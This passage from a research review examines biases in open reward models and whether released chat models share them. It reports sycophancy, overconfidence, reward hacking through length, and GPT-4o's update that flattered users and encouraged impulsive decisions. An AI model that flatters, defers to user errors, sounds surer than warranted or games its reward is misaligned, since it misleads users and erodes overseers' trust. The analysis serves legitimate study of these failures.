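The last column comes from a separate test of calibration, which is how well stated confidence tracks correctness. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and noted which label earned the highest score. They then measured how strongly that label correlated with whether the reward model had originally picked the correct answer. A well-calibrated model would favour "high" on questions it gets right and "low" on questions it gets wrong. Skywork-Llama-8B did best, at 0.35, yet it had one of the largest penalties for hedging. Its scores partly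 reflect when confidence is warranted, but it still marks answers down too much for plainly expressing doubt.

Removing the uncertainty direction works well against hedging, cutting the average drop in accuracy from 22.6 points to roughly zero. The corrected models still tended to prefer plain answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they ranked wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the correction, so the benchmark did not reflect the large change in how the models treat uncertainty.

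Removing the component needed more caution with the confidence labels. Removing all of it raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. In the two Llama-based models, the component apparently carried useful information as well as bias. Removing half of it (α = 0.5) raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation to 0.33 and left Skywork-Llama-8B's about the same.

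The hedging test relies on one stock phrase, so some of the penalty may be a reaction to that wording, which reads oddly before an arithmetic answer. Fein and colleagues also measured the models against an ideal instead of collecting human votes, and votes might have hidden the problem. Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that human raters in preference datasets are biased against expressions of uncertainty, and that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A reward model that penalizes hedging may therefore predict its raters' choices quite accurately. It is still biased, because the preference puts wrong answers above right ones. A preference for structure, by contrast, does not in itself reduce accuracy.

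### Jargon and vagueness

Of the features Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, jargon and vagueness produced the most disagreement between reward models and people, with miscalibration above 50% for both. The reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The models therefore have a strong bias toward jargon relative to people, even though their own rate is close to 50%.

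In the vagueness test, GPT-4o rewrote answers to questions about language-processing research so that they covered many aspects of the topic without detail. The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. The human raters agreed with one another more on vagueness than on any other feature, but they were the paper's own authors, chosen because the questions needed expertise, and they knew the experiment's purpose. In the example printed in the paper, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific answer is prose, so the models' apparent preference for vagueness could partly be a preference for lists.

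Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the rejected answer was longer, vaguer or had more jargon. The skew rate fell to just over 23% for jargon, to 38.5% for vagueness and to 45.2% for length. Average accuracy on the original RewardBench dropped by only about 0.9%.

### Which biases are consistent across models

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise hedging, and all five can favour answers that agree with a user's error. The models are not independent, because three share a training pipeline and two share a Llama base. But they come from three developers and include both a weak model from 2023 and the leader on RewardBench 2, so a quirk of one dataset or base model is unlikely to explain these results.

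Length bias and position bias both differ in direction between reward models. DeBERTa and the earlier Skywork-trained models reward extra words, while the newer models give padded answers lower scores. DeBERTa does better when the right option in a question comes last, and the other four do better when it comes first. The reversal in length bias seems to result from developers' efforts to correct a bias they already knew about. A commercial laboratory may likewise have corrected its private reward model too little or too much, and outsiders would not know which.

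A released chat model that sounds surer than it should matches the preferences of every reward model in this group, but a long-winded one matches those of DeBERTa and the earlier Skywork-trained models and not the newer ones. Anyone who says that a chat model shares the length bias of open reward models therefore has to specify which reward models, and on what kind of answer.

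## Whether released chat models lean the same way

The audits show which features open reward models score too highly. To find out whether released chat models share those biases, researchers also have to measure the chat models in a way that makes the results comparable.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of reward models and chat models should use the same prompts for both, because a bias can vary widely with the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured a user's wrong answer more than four times as often in math as on factual questions. If one researcher tested it on math and another tested a chat model on factual questions, the subject alone could explain any difference between the two models.

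Both tests also need the same definition of the feature. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy across the stages of training, uses three benchmarks that define it differently. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues back, with rebuttals that escalate from a simple objection to one with citations. Another counts how often the model agrees with the user's stated opinion. The third measures how far the model goes to protect the user's self-image. A chat model could do well on one and badly on another. Fein and colleagues' test of reward models differs from all three because the user suggests an answer before the model has given one.

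To test a chat model, the researcher counts how often the feature appears in its replies when nobody has asked for it. That count means little without a human baseline, since people also agree with each other, hedge and ramble. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses crowd workers' replies as the baseline for the self-image benchmark, and the same judge model scores both these and the chat models' replies. If the judge labels replies as flattery too often, it inflates both counts, so the difference between them is less affected.

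Two differences then summarise the comparison. The first is between the skew rates of the reward model, p(R), and of people, p(H). The second is between the shares of answers in which the chat model, f(C), and human writers, f(H), use the feature.

excess preference = p(R) − p(H)

excess use = f(C) − f(H)

Suppose people choose the hedged version of an answer in 40% of pairs and a reward model does so in 5%. The reward model's excess preference is −35 points. If people hedge in 30% of their own answers and the chat model hedges in 10%, the chat model's excess use is −20 points. Both are negative, so the two models lean the same way. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on how often hedged answers are chosen and the second on how often they are written. A match on one feature is weak evidence, because the signs would agree half the time if they were unrelated and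 equally likely to be positive or negative. Under the same assumptions, they would agree on all of five independent features only once in 32.

### Chat models as judges

A chat model can also reveal a preference when asked to choose between two answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same kind of counterfactual pairs as they gave the four reward models, with human votes for comparison. Their test meets every requirement above except that it doesn't count what the chat models write.

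The chat models, acting as judges, chose the flattering response in about 75 to 85% of pairs, 25 to 35 percentage points more often than people did. The open reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, so the two kinds of model lean in opposite directions on flattery.

The result for vagueness was the opposite. Both the judges and the reward models chose vague answers more often than people did. The judges disagreed with people most on vagueness and length.

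The format may account for part of the gap on flattery. A reward model scores each answer separately, but a judge sees both at once, so a flattering sentence stands out beside a version without it. But people also saw both answers together and were evenly split, so the format alone can't explain why the judges favored flattery more than people did.

GPT-4o's 75% figure describes its choices between two finished texts, not the share of its own replies that flatter users. That share depends on every stage of training, and a developer can train a model to write more candidly without changing how it judges. To measure how often chat models flatter users, researchers need to examine what the models write.

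### What chat models write

Lamparth and colleagues analysed replies from eight chat models, mostly older ones, to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were three versions of Llama, two of Mistral, and one each of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. The researchers kept only posts in which the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. For each post, the dataset has a model's free-text reply and a verdict the model gave separately. A judge model labelled whether the reply endorsed what the poster had done.

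Of 14,375 replies, 38.7% endorsed the poster. The separate verdicts cleared the poster 44.4% of the time. The two measures agreed in 72.1% of cases, compared with about 51% expected by chance at those rates. So a chat model's reply may endorse the poster even when its separate verdict finds the poster at fault.

The forum's verdicts provide a human standard, but the selection of posts makes sycophancy look more common than it may be. Every poster was at fault according to the forum, so any mistake counts as siding with the user, and a model that tossed a coin would clear half of them. The dataset also contains 2,000 other posts, which could show whether models err in the poster's favour more often than against it. The analysis leaves them out because its question is whether sycophancy goes with length. It fits the equation

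length = b₀ + b₁S + m + u + e

where S is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 otherwise, m adjusts for the model's usual length, u adjusts for the post, and e is whatever remains. The coefficient b₁ is then the difference in length between sycophantic and other replies, after those adjustments.

Replies that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter, with a 95% confidence interval of 108.9 to 140.0. When S came from the separate verdict, the difference was only 15 characters, and the interval just included zero. Endorsing replies were shorter on average in six of the eight models. One explanation is that tactfully telling someone they behaved badly takes more words. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and cut their average reply from 877 characters to 734. A chat model that writes long replies is therefore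 not necessarily sycophantic, and researchers have to measure length and sycophancy separately.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made a larger and more recent comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to divide a portfolio or how much money to share, asked which way each person was leaning, and let some of them discuss the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. Overall, it offered 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Language models did most of the rating, and their ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

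Conlon and Schwardmann then sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The first chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model in the group, and newer models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy. The experiment had no human advisers, so it doesn't show how much a friend or colleague would also have favoured the person's side. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

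Anthropic's own figures for its 2026 models look much lower. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that an automated audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 at 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is less sycophantic. Each score averages roughly 4,000 investigations. The audit defines sycophancy as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. A polite reply with eight arguments for the user's plan and five against might therefore score low, yet it would show about the same tilt as Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot. Anthropic ran the audit itself, and the reported scores have no human baseline.

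Lamparth and colleagues measured the confidence of one small, older chat model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, before training it further. They asked it 1,000 trivia questions and had it give the probability that each answer was right. The stated probabilities averaged 81%, but only 56% of the answers were right. They still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since a randomly chosen right answer had about a 71% chance of having a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. This overconfidence is consistent with the reward models' bias against hedging, but stating a probability is a different task from choosing whether to hedge, and a 3-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

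The same model changed 65% of its initially correct answers to incorrect ones after a user questioned them. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also favoured users' errors, but on different questions and in a single turn of conversation.

There is less evidence about length in the newest chat models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* collects user reports that Opus 5 wrote circuitous prose and Opus 5.5 was clearer, and includes prompts and scripts for comparing the wordiness of earlier Claude versions. User reports can reveal a problem, but they don't show how much longer a model's answers are than the ones people would write or prefer.

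### Refusal style

Researchers have come closest to a matched comparison of writing on refusal style. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how people react to different refusal styles, which styles chat models use and how reward models score them. They had GPT-4o generate questions that look harmless but could serve a bad purpose, each with a benign and a malicious motive. They kept 45 questions after GPT-4o and human annotators checked the motives. For example, a question about how companies prevent network intrusions could come from an IT specialist or from someone planning a break-in.

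GPT-4o wrote five answers to each question: a flat refusal with no reason, an explained refusal, a redirection that declines but offers something related, partial help, and full help that answers the question. Partial help discusses the topic in general terms, without useful specifics and without admitting that it holds anything back.

In the human study, 480 participants in the United States role-played the motives for 20 of the questions and rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. The published regression gives these average ratings.

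| Answer | Helpful | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial help | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Flat refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Partial help did best of the four ways of holding back. Zheng and colleagues say it cuts negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusal. That is true of the increase in frustration over full help, which is 1.11 points with partial help and 2.85 with flat refusal. The frustration rating itself is about a third lower, at 3.41 with partial help and 5.15 with flat refusal.

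These ratings are a poor standard for safety. Participants preferred full help even when playing someone with a malicious motive, and the motive explained almost none of the variation in their ratings of how ethically appropriate an answer was. They also rated partial help as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although partial help hides the fact that the model is withholding something. A reward model that gives partial help a low score might be penalising evasion, which a careful judge could support.

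The researchers gave nine chat models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all 45 questions with no motive, a benign one or a malicious one. They added 440 openly harmful-looking requests from another dataset. The models used partial help less often than the other ways of holding back, including when the motive was malicious. The GPT-4 models refused flatly most often, and Claude tended to redirect. Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 often explained their refusals when the motive was malicious.

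Five open reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then scored the five kinds of answer under the same conditions. Among the answers that held back full help, partial help often ranked last. When the motive was malicious, several models ranked flat refusal first. However, two of the open reward models ranked full help first on the harmful-looking requests whatever the motive, so open reward models do not all share one refusal style.

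The reward models' low scores for partial help also depend on context. Zheng and colleagues report that malicious motives shifted the models' preference on the harmless-looking questions from full and partial help to flat and explained refusals. That implies the models scored partial help fairly well when the motive was benign. Reward models and chat models overlap most clearly on malicious requests, where both tend to favour an open refusal over a vague answer. But an open refusal may be the right response to such a request, in which case the shared preference isn't a bias.

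The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the five answers to a question differ in length and content as well as refusal style, so they are not counterfactual pairs. Second, GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, classified the chat models' replies, and was both one of the six scorers and one of the nine chat models under test. A quirk in how GPT-4o handles partial help could therefore skew several results in the same direction.

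Later work confirms that newer chat models refuse openly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20. The models complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with 4%. A safety filter blocked another 2%, and the models refused nearly all the rest. Most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which places the blame on the user, instead of citing their own rules or limits. They softened refusals mainly by offering or providing a safer alternative.

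The 4% figure does not directly update the earlier finding, because Li and colleagues count partial compliance only when a reply delivers a recognisable part of what the user requested. Under their rules, a vague, general answer like those GPT-4o wrote for the earlier study might count as a refusal or an alternative. Their judge model also agreed with human labels less often on alternatives (83%) than on whether a refusal was explicit (99%).

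None of the 77 refusals that Li and colleagues labelled by hand contained a hedge. People often soften refusals with hedges and apologies, according to the linguistic research that the paper draws on. The lack of hedges fits the low scores that reward models give to hedged answers. But the audits tested hedging on factual and math questions, and Li and colleagues did not score the refusals with a reward model.

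### How the features compare

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with chat models judging the same pairs, and Zheng and colleagues compared reward models with chat models answering the same questions. None of the studies described here measures how often a released chat model writes too much, defers to a user's error or sounds too sure, and also tests open reward models for that bias on the same prompts with a human baseline. Any match on those biases therefore comes from comparing separate experiments.

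| Feature | Open reward models | Released chat models | People | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Earlier ones favour longer answers; newer ones penalise heavy padding | As judges, differ from people more on length than on most features; only user reports on the writing of 2026 models | Dislike padding, often like detail | Fair for judging, poor for writing |
| Deferring to a user's error | All five favour the error, in 24 to 63% of cases | Llama 3.2 3B drops 65% of its correct answers when questioned | No baseline in either test | Weak, with different prompts and definitions |
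| Flattering wording | Choose it slightly less often than people | As judges, choose it in 75 to 85% of pairs; as advisers, favour the user's side | Choose it about half the time | Good for judging, where the two do not match |
| Vagueness | Choose it in about 61% of pairs | As judges, also choose it more often than people | Choose it less often | Fair, but for judging only |
| Confidence | Penalise hedging, even in right answers | Llama 3.2 3B claims 81% confidence and is right 56% of the time | Raters tend to mark hedging down | Weak, with different tasks and one small chat model |
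| Refusal style | Often rank partial help low, especially with a malicious motive, but disagree with one another | Mostly refuse openly; partial help is rare | Prefer full help, then partial help | Best for writing, though GPT-4o wrote the answers that the reward models scored |

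## The case that chat models learned to exploit the bias

The most direct explanation for the overlap is exploitation, in which the reward scores a feature too highly and training amplifies it until answers contain far more of it than people want. AI labs also train on learned rewards, so their chat models could easily pick up the kinds of bias researchers find in open reward models.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) concludes that reward models are the main reason reinforcement learning makes answers longer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same explanation for overconfidence.

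If chat models learned a feature by exploiting the bias, that feature should become more common during reward training. It should increase more when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker, and become rarer when developers correct the reward and change nothing else. Researchers can test these predictions on models they train themselves, but outsiders can't test them on a commercial chat model.

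### Length

Singhal and colleagues started from fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B, an early Meta model, and used three collections of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with prompts designed to make one of them worse. For each collection, the researchers trained a reward model and then trained a chat model against it with proximal policy optimisation.

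| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before reward training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after reward training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preference data favour longer answers only mildly, but the reward models favour them strongly. The correlations in the table are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain them. Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently each reward model ranked its training pairs. The models learned little from most pairs, and where they were confident, they usually ranked the longer answer higher, even when that ranking was wrong. A reward model can therefore exaggerate a bias in its data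 before reinforcement learning begins.

To calculate the last row of the table, the researchers grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. That estimate is shaky because few of the trained model's answers were as short as the original ones. In a second run with a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain not due to length was 15%. On Stack, that share was more than half, possibly because the answers were already near the length limit and could not get much longer.

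Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges built from OpenAI models preferred the length-only model's answers to the fine-tuned model's in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and the learned-reward model's averaged 230, so nearly doubling the length added only two percentage points, even with judges that may themselves favour long answers.

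The results for the other two predictions were mixed. Tripling the penalty for leaving the starting model cut the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but it made almost no difference on Stack or RLCD. Correcting the reward worked best on Stack. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained a new reward model on the rest. The resulting chat model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the balanced data barely reduced the reward model's correlation with length, and the answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82.

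The Stack result is good evidence that the reward caused the extra length, because only the preference data behind the reward changed. It comes from a small 2023 model, though, and developers have deliberately reduced the preference for length in newer reward models.

### Confidence

Leng and colleagues tested reward models for a bias towards confidence by attaching different confidence scores to copies of the same answer. The prompt included an instruction to give a score from 0 to 10. One copy ended with a random score from 7 to 10, and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair.

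The researchers then used a reward model with this bias to train Llama 3 8B in two ways. In plain training, they added no requests for a confidence score, while in the other version they added one to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They reported each model's accuracy and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps.

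If a model is overconfident in every group, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy back gives the average confidence. If the model is underconfident in some groups, the sum is an upper limit on its average confidence. The table shows these sums for tests in which the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Test | Before reward training | After plain training | After training with confidence requests |
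|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Science questions | 96.6% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Common sense | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| Common misconceptions | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| Counting objects | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Professional knowledge | 91.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

Plain training raised the implied confidence by less than two percentage points on every test. When some training prompts included a request for a confidence score, the model's stated confidence was afterward near certainty almost everywhere. On the common-sense questions, it became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

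Leng and colleagues describe plain training as harmful to calibration, but their own results for Llama 3 8B are more favourable to it. Plain training lowered the calibration error in nine of 12 tests (six with direct answers and six with written reasoning), mainly because accuracy rose. Training with confidence requests raised the error in nine of the 12.

They also corrected the reward model by training it further to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones, then used it to repeat the chat model training that included confidence requests. On the common-sense questions, the calibration error fell from 0.222 to 0.121, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. The prompts were the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the reward. The bias can reach a chat model, but in these experiments it had a large effect only when the training prompts asked for the feature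 that the reward model overvalued.

### A bias that did not spread

In a more recent experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the scores of a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Researchers had already audited this reward model, which is listed as Skywork-Llama-8B in the audit results above.

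The researchers wanted to know what happens when a developer penalises length. They changed the reward to

r′ = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

and tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens. All the runs lasted 600 steps, with β = 0.02 and prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
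|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, did not change, so the model had not simply lost its knowledge. How often it gave up correct answers under questioning also showed no statistically significant change.

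The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43. Fifteen of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher stated confidence. The penalised model is overconfident mostly because it is wrong more often without lowering its stated confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already give higher scores to answers without them. But the experiment varied only the size of the penalty, so it doesn't show whether the reward model's bias against hedging contributed or whether the penalty would have had the same effect alone. Training with the length penalty and no reward model would help to separate the two.

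The runs without a penalty are a more direct test of exploitation. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, this reward model scored hedged correct answers below unhedged wrong ones more than half the time. If that bias passed directly into chat models, training on the reward model's scores should have made the Llama model more confident. Instead, its stated confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels, which could have several explanations.

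The audit measured the effect of adding "I'm not entirely sure" to an answer, while the experiment measured the model's stated probability that it was right. A model could stop writing such phrases and still report 80%, so the experiment would show no change. UltraFeedback's prompts are also general instructions, and probably few of them ask for a probability. The results from Leng and colleagues suggest that training without such prompts has little effect on stated confidence.

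Training also depends on which answers the model produces. An auditor can add a hedge to any answer, but GRPO compares only answers sampled from the model. If none of the sampled answers to a prompt contains a hedge, the reward model's bias against hedging cannot affect their ranking, so training on that prompt cannot teach the model to avoid hedging. When some answers are hedged, they may still score higher if they are better in other ways.

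Finally, real training may stop far from the optimum. At λ = 8, each extra token lowers the reward by 0.08 points. Of two otherwise equal answers, the optimal policy at β = 0.02 would be about 55 times as likely to give the one that is a token shorter. Yet the penalised model's answers became only 17% shorter. Shortening them further may have reduced the reward for content too much, or 600 steps may not have been enough.

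An audit therefore shows what a reward model favours, but not how much a given training run will amplify that preference. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can establish that a correction to a reward worked.

### What laboratories have reported

A few laboratories have published findings from examining their own rewards. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

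OpenAI found that 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from responses using the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose instructions asked for playful language. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this setting, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. The instructions could explain some of this difference.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison resembles the audits of open reward models, but the answers could also have differed in other ways. For example, an answer that mentioned a goblin might have scored higher because it was more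 playful.

OpenAI rewarded the habit only when the training prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the style over to other conversations. It also found many examples with creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and some of these examples may have been answers from earlier models.

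This is strong evidence of exploitation in a released chat model. OpenAI found a reward that favoured the feature, watched the feature grow during training, and traced its spread to prompts where the reward did not apply. However, OpenAI's account includes no controlled comparison. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the company withdrew the Nerdy personality, but the withdrawal removed the personality's instructions from users' conversations without retraining the model. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so any further fall would not show how much each change contributed.

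The case of GPT-4o is more serious and less certain. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considers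 any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

If that assessment is right, GPT-4o's main reward opposed sycophancy, and an outsider who inferred from the model's flattery that its main reward model favoured flattery would have been wrong. The flattery resulted from a second reward and the balance between the two. A chat model's behaviour reflects all its rewards combined, so an audit of any one of them can be misleading.

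The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it partly for that reason, although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The reward may have predicted users' immediate reactions fairly well, but it was a poor guide to what was good for them. Agreement that encourages an impulsive decision is a bias under the definition used here, even if the user enjoys it.

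The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes another kind of reward. For tasks such as creative writing, where a program cannot check the answer, Kimi K2 judges its own outputs. It writes several answers, then compares them in pairs against written criteria, some of which are meant to prevent the model from exploiting the reward. Moonshot first used a mix of public and private preference data to teach the model to judge, then kept adjusting its judgement during training using results from tasks with checkable answers.

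A model that scores its own answers could reward its own habits. If Kimi K2 tends to write confidently and also tends to score confident answers higher, each round of training could strengthen the habit. The checkable tasks might limit this, since a confident wrong answer fails them, but they would help less on questions of taste or opinion.

Moonshot also limited length directly. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* notes that reinforcement learning often makes answers much longer. This can improve results on hard reasoning problems, but on other tasks the benefit often doesn't justify the extra length. Moonshot therefore set a token budget for each type of task, and cut off and penalised answers that exceeded it. It reports that this made the model more concise. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty also reduced accuracy and raised confidence. Moonshot's penalty may do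 less harm because it applies only above a limit, but a developer who uses one has reason to measure both accuracy and confidence.

Kimi K2's budgets suggest a different source for long answers in chat models. Training on checkable problems can make answers longer because longer reasoning solves more of the problems. The habit may then carry over into ordinary conversation, as the goblins did. If so, the model would be wordy even if no reward model had overvalued length.

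### From these cases to other chat models

The experiments and OpenAI's accounts show that chat models can pick up a habit from a flawed reward, but not that the biases of open reward models explain the habits of released chat models. In each commercial case, the company's staff investigated its own rewards, and none of the accounts compares those rewards with an open reward model.

Such a comparison would have been little help with the goblins. The Nerdy reward was specific to one personality, and an auditor of a general-purpose open reward model would have had no reason to look for a bias toward creature words. Even if an automated search had found one, the match would have been a coincidence unless the two rewards shared data or a base model. With GPT-4o, an audit might even have been reassuring, because the open reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers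 slightly less often than people did.

To show that a chat model learned a habit by exploiting a bias in its reward, a researcher has to show that the private reward had the same bias as the open one, and that training amplified it. The Skywork experiment met the first condition because it used the audited reward model in training, but the second condition failed, since stated confidence did not rise. When the private reward is unknown, both conditions are in doubt.

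Published cases may also make amplification look more common than it is. OpenAI investigated the goblins because users and employees noticed them. When a reward slightly favours a feature but never makes it common, nobody has a reason to investigate.

A feature can also remain after the reward that encouraged it is gone. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained creature words, so either a reward or the data could have produced the increase. An outsider who tested only the finished model could not tell which.

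## The case that shared preference data explain the overlap

Open reward models and chat models could share biases because both learned from similar human judgements. The people who compare answers may like lists, distrust hedging or favour answers that agree with them. A preference dataset records these tastes, an open reward model learns to predict them, and a chat model learns to satisfy them. The chat model's developer may use a private reward model in training, but on this view that model only reproduces the raters' preferences.

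If people like structured answers, a reward model that scores them higher is accurate, and a chat model that writes them isn't exploiting an error. Shared preferences could explain the overlap even if the datasets differ, as long as the raters that different companies hire have similar tastes. The data did overlap in at least one case, because Anthropic trained the private reward model for Claude 2 partly on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that it had also published.

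### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of whether human raters reward agreement. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on these comparisons correctly predicted the rater's choice for 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

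Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' preferences, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A preference this weak could produce a strong tendency in a model only through the amplification that the exploitation account describes. If a feature wins 56% of otherwise even comparisons, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would raise the share of answers with that feature from 50% to about 92%.

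The Claude 2 reward model had some of the expected bias. Sharma and colleagues gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The model scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These rates overstate what would happen with ordinary answers, because the researchers used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each agreeable answer.

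The results for ordinary answers were mixed. Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 samples reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user claimed to like and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the preference comparisons used to train the reward model cannot be its only source.

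Fixed lists of features can miss what raters care about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead derived the features from the data. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then broke each difference into a few recurring features, and a language model described each feature in words. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

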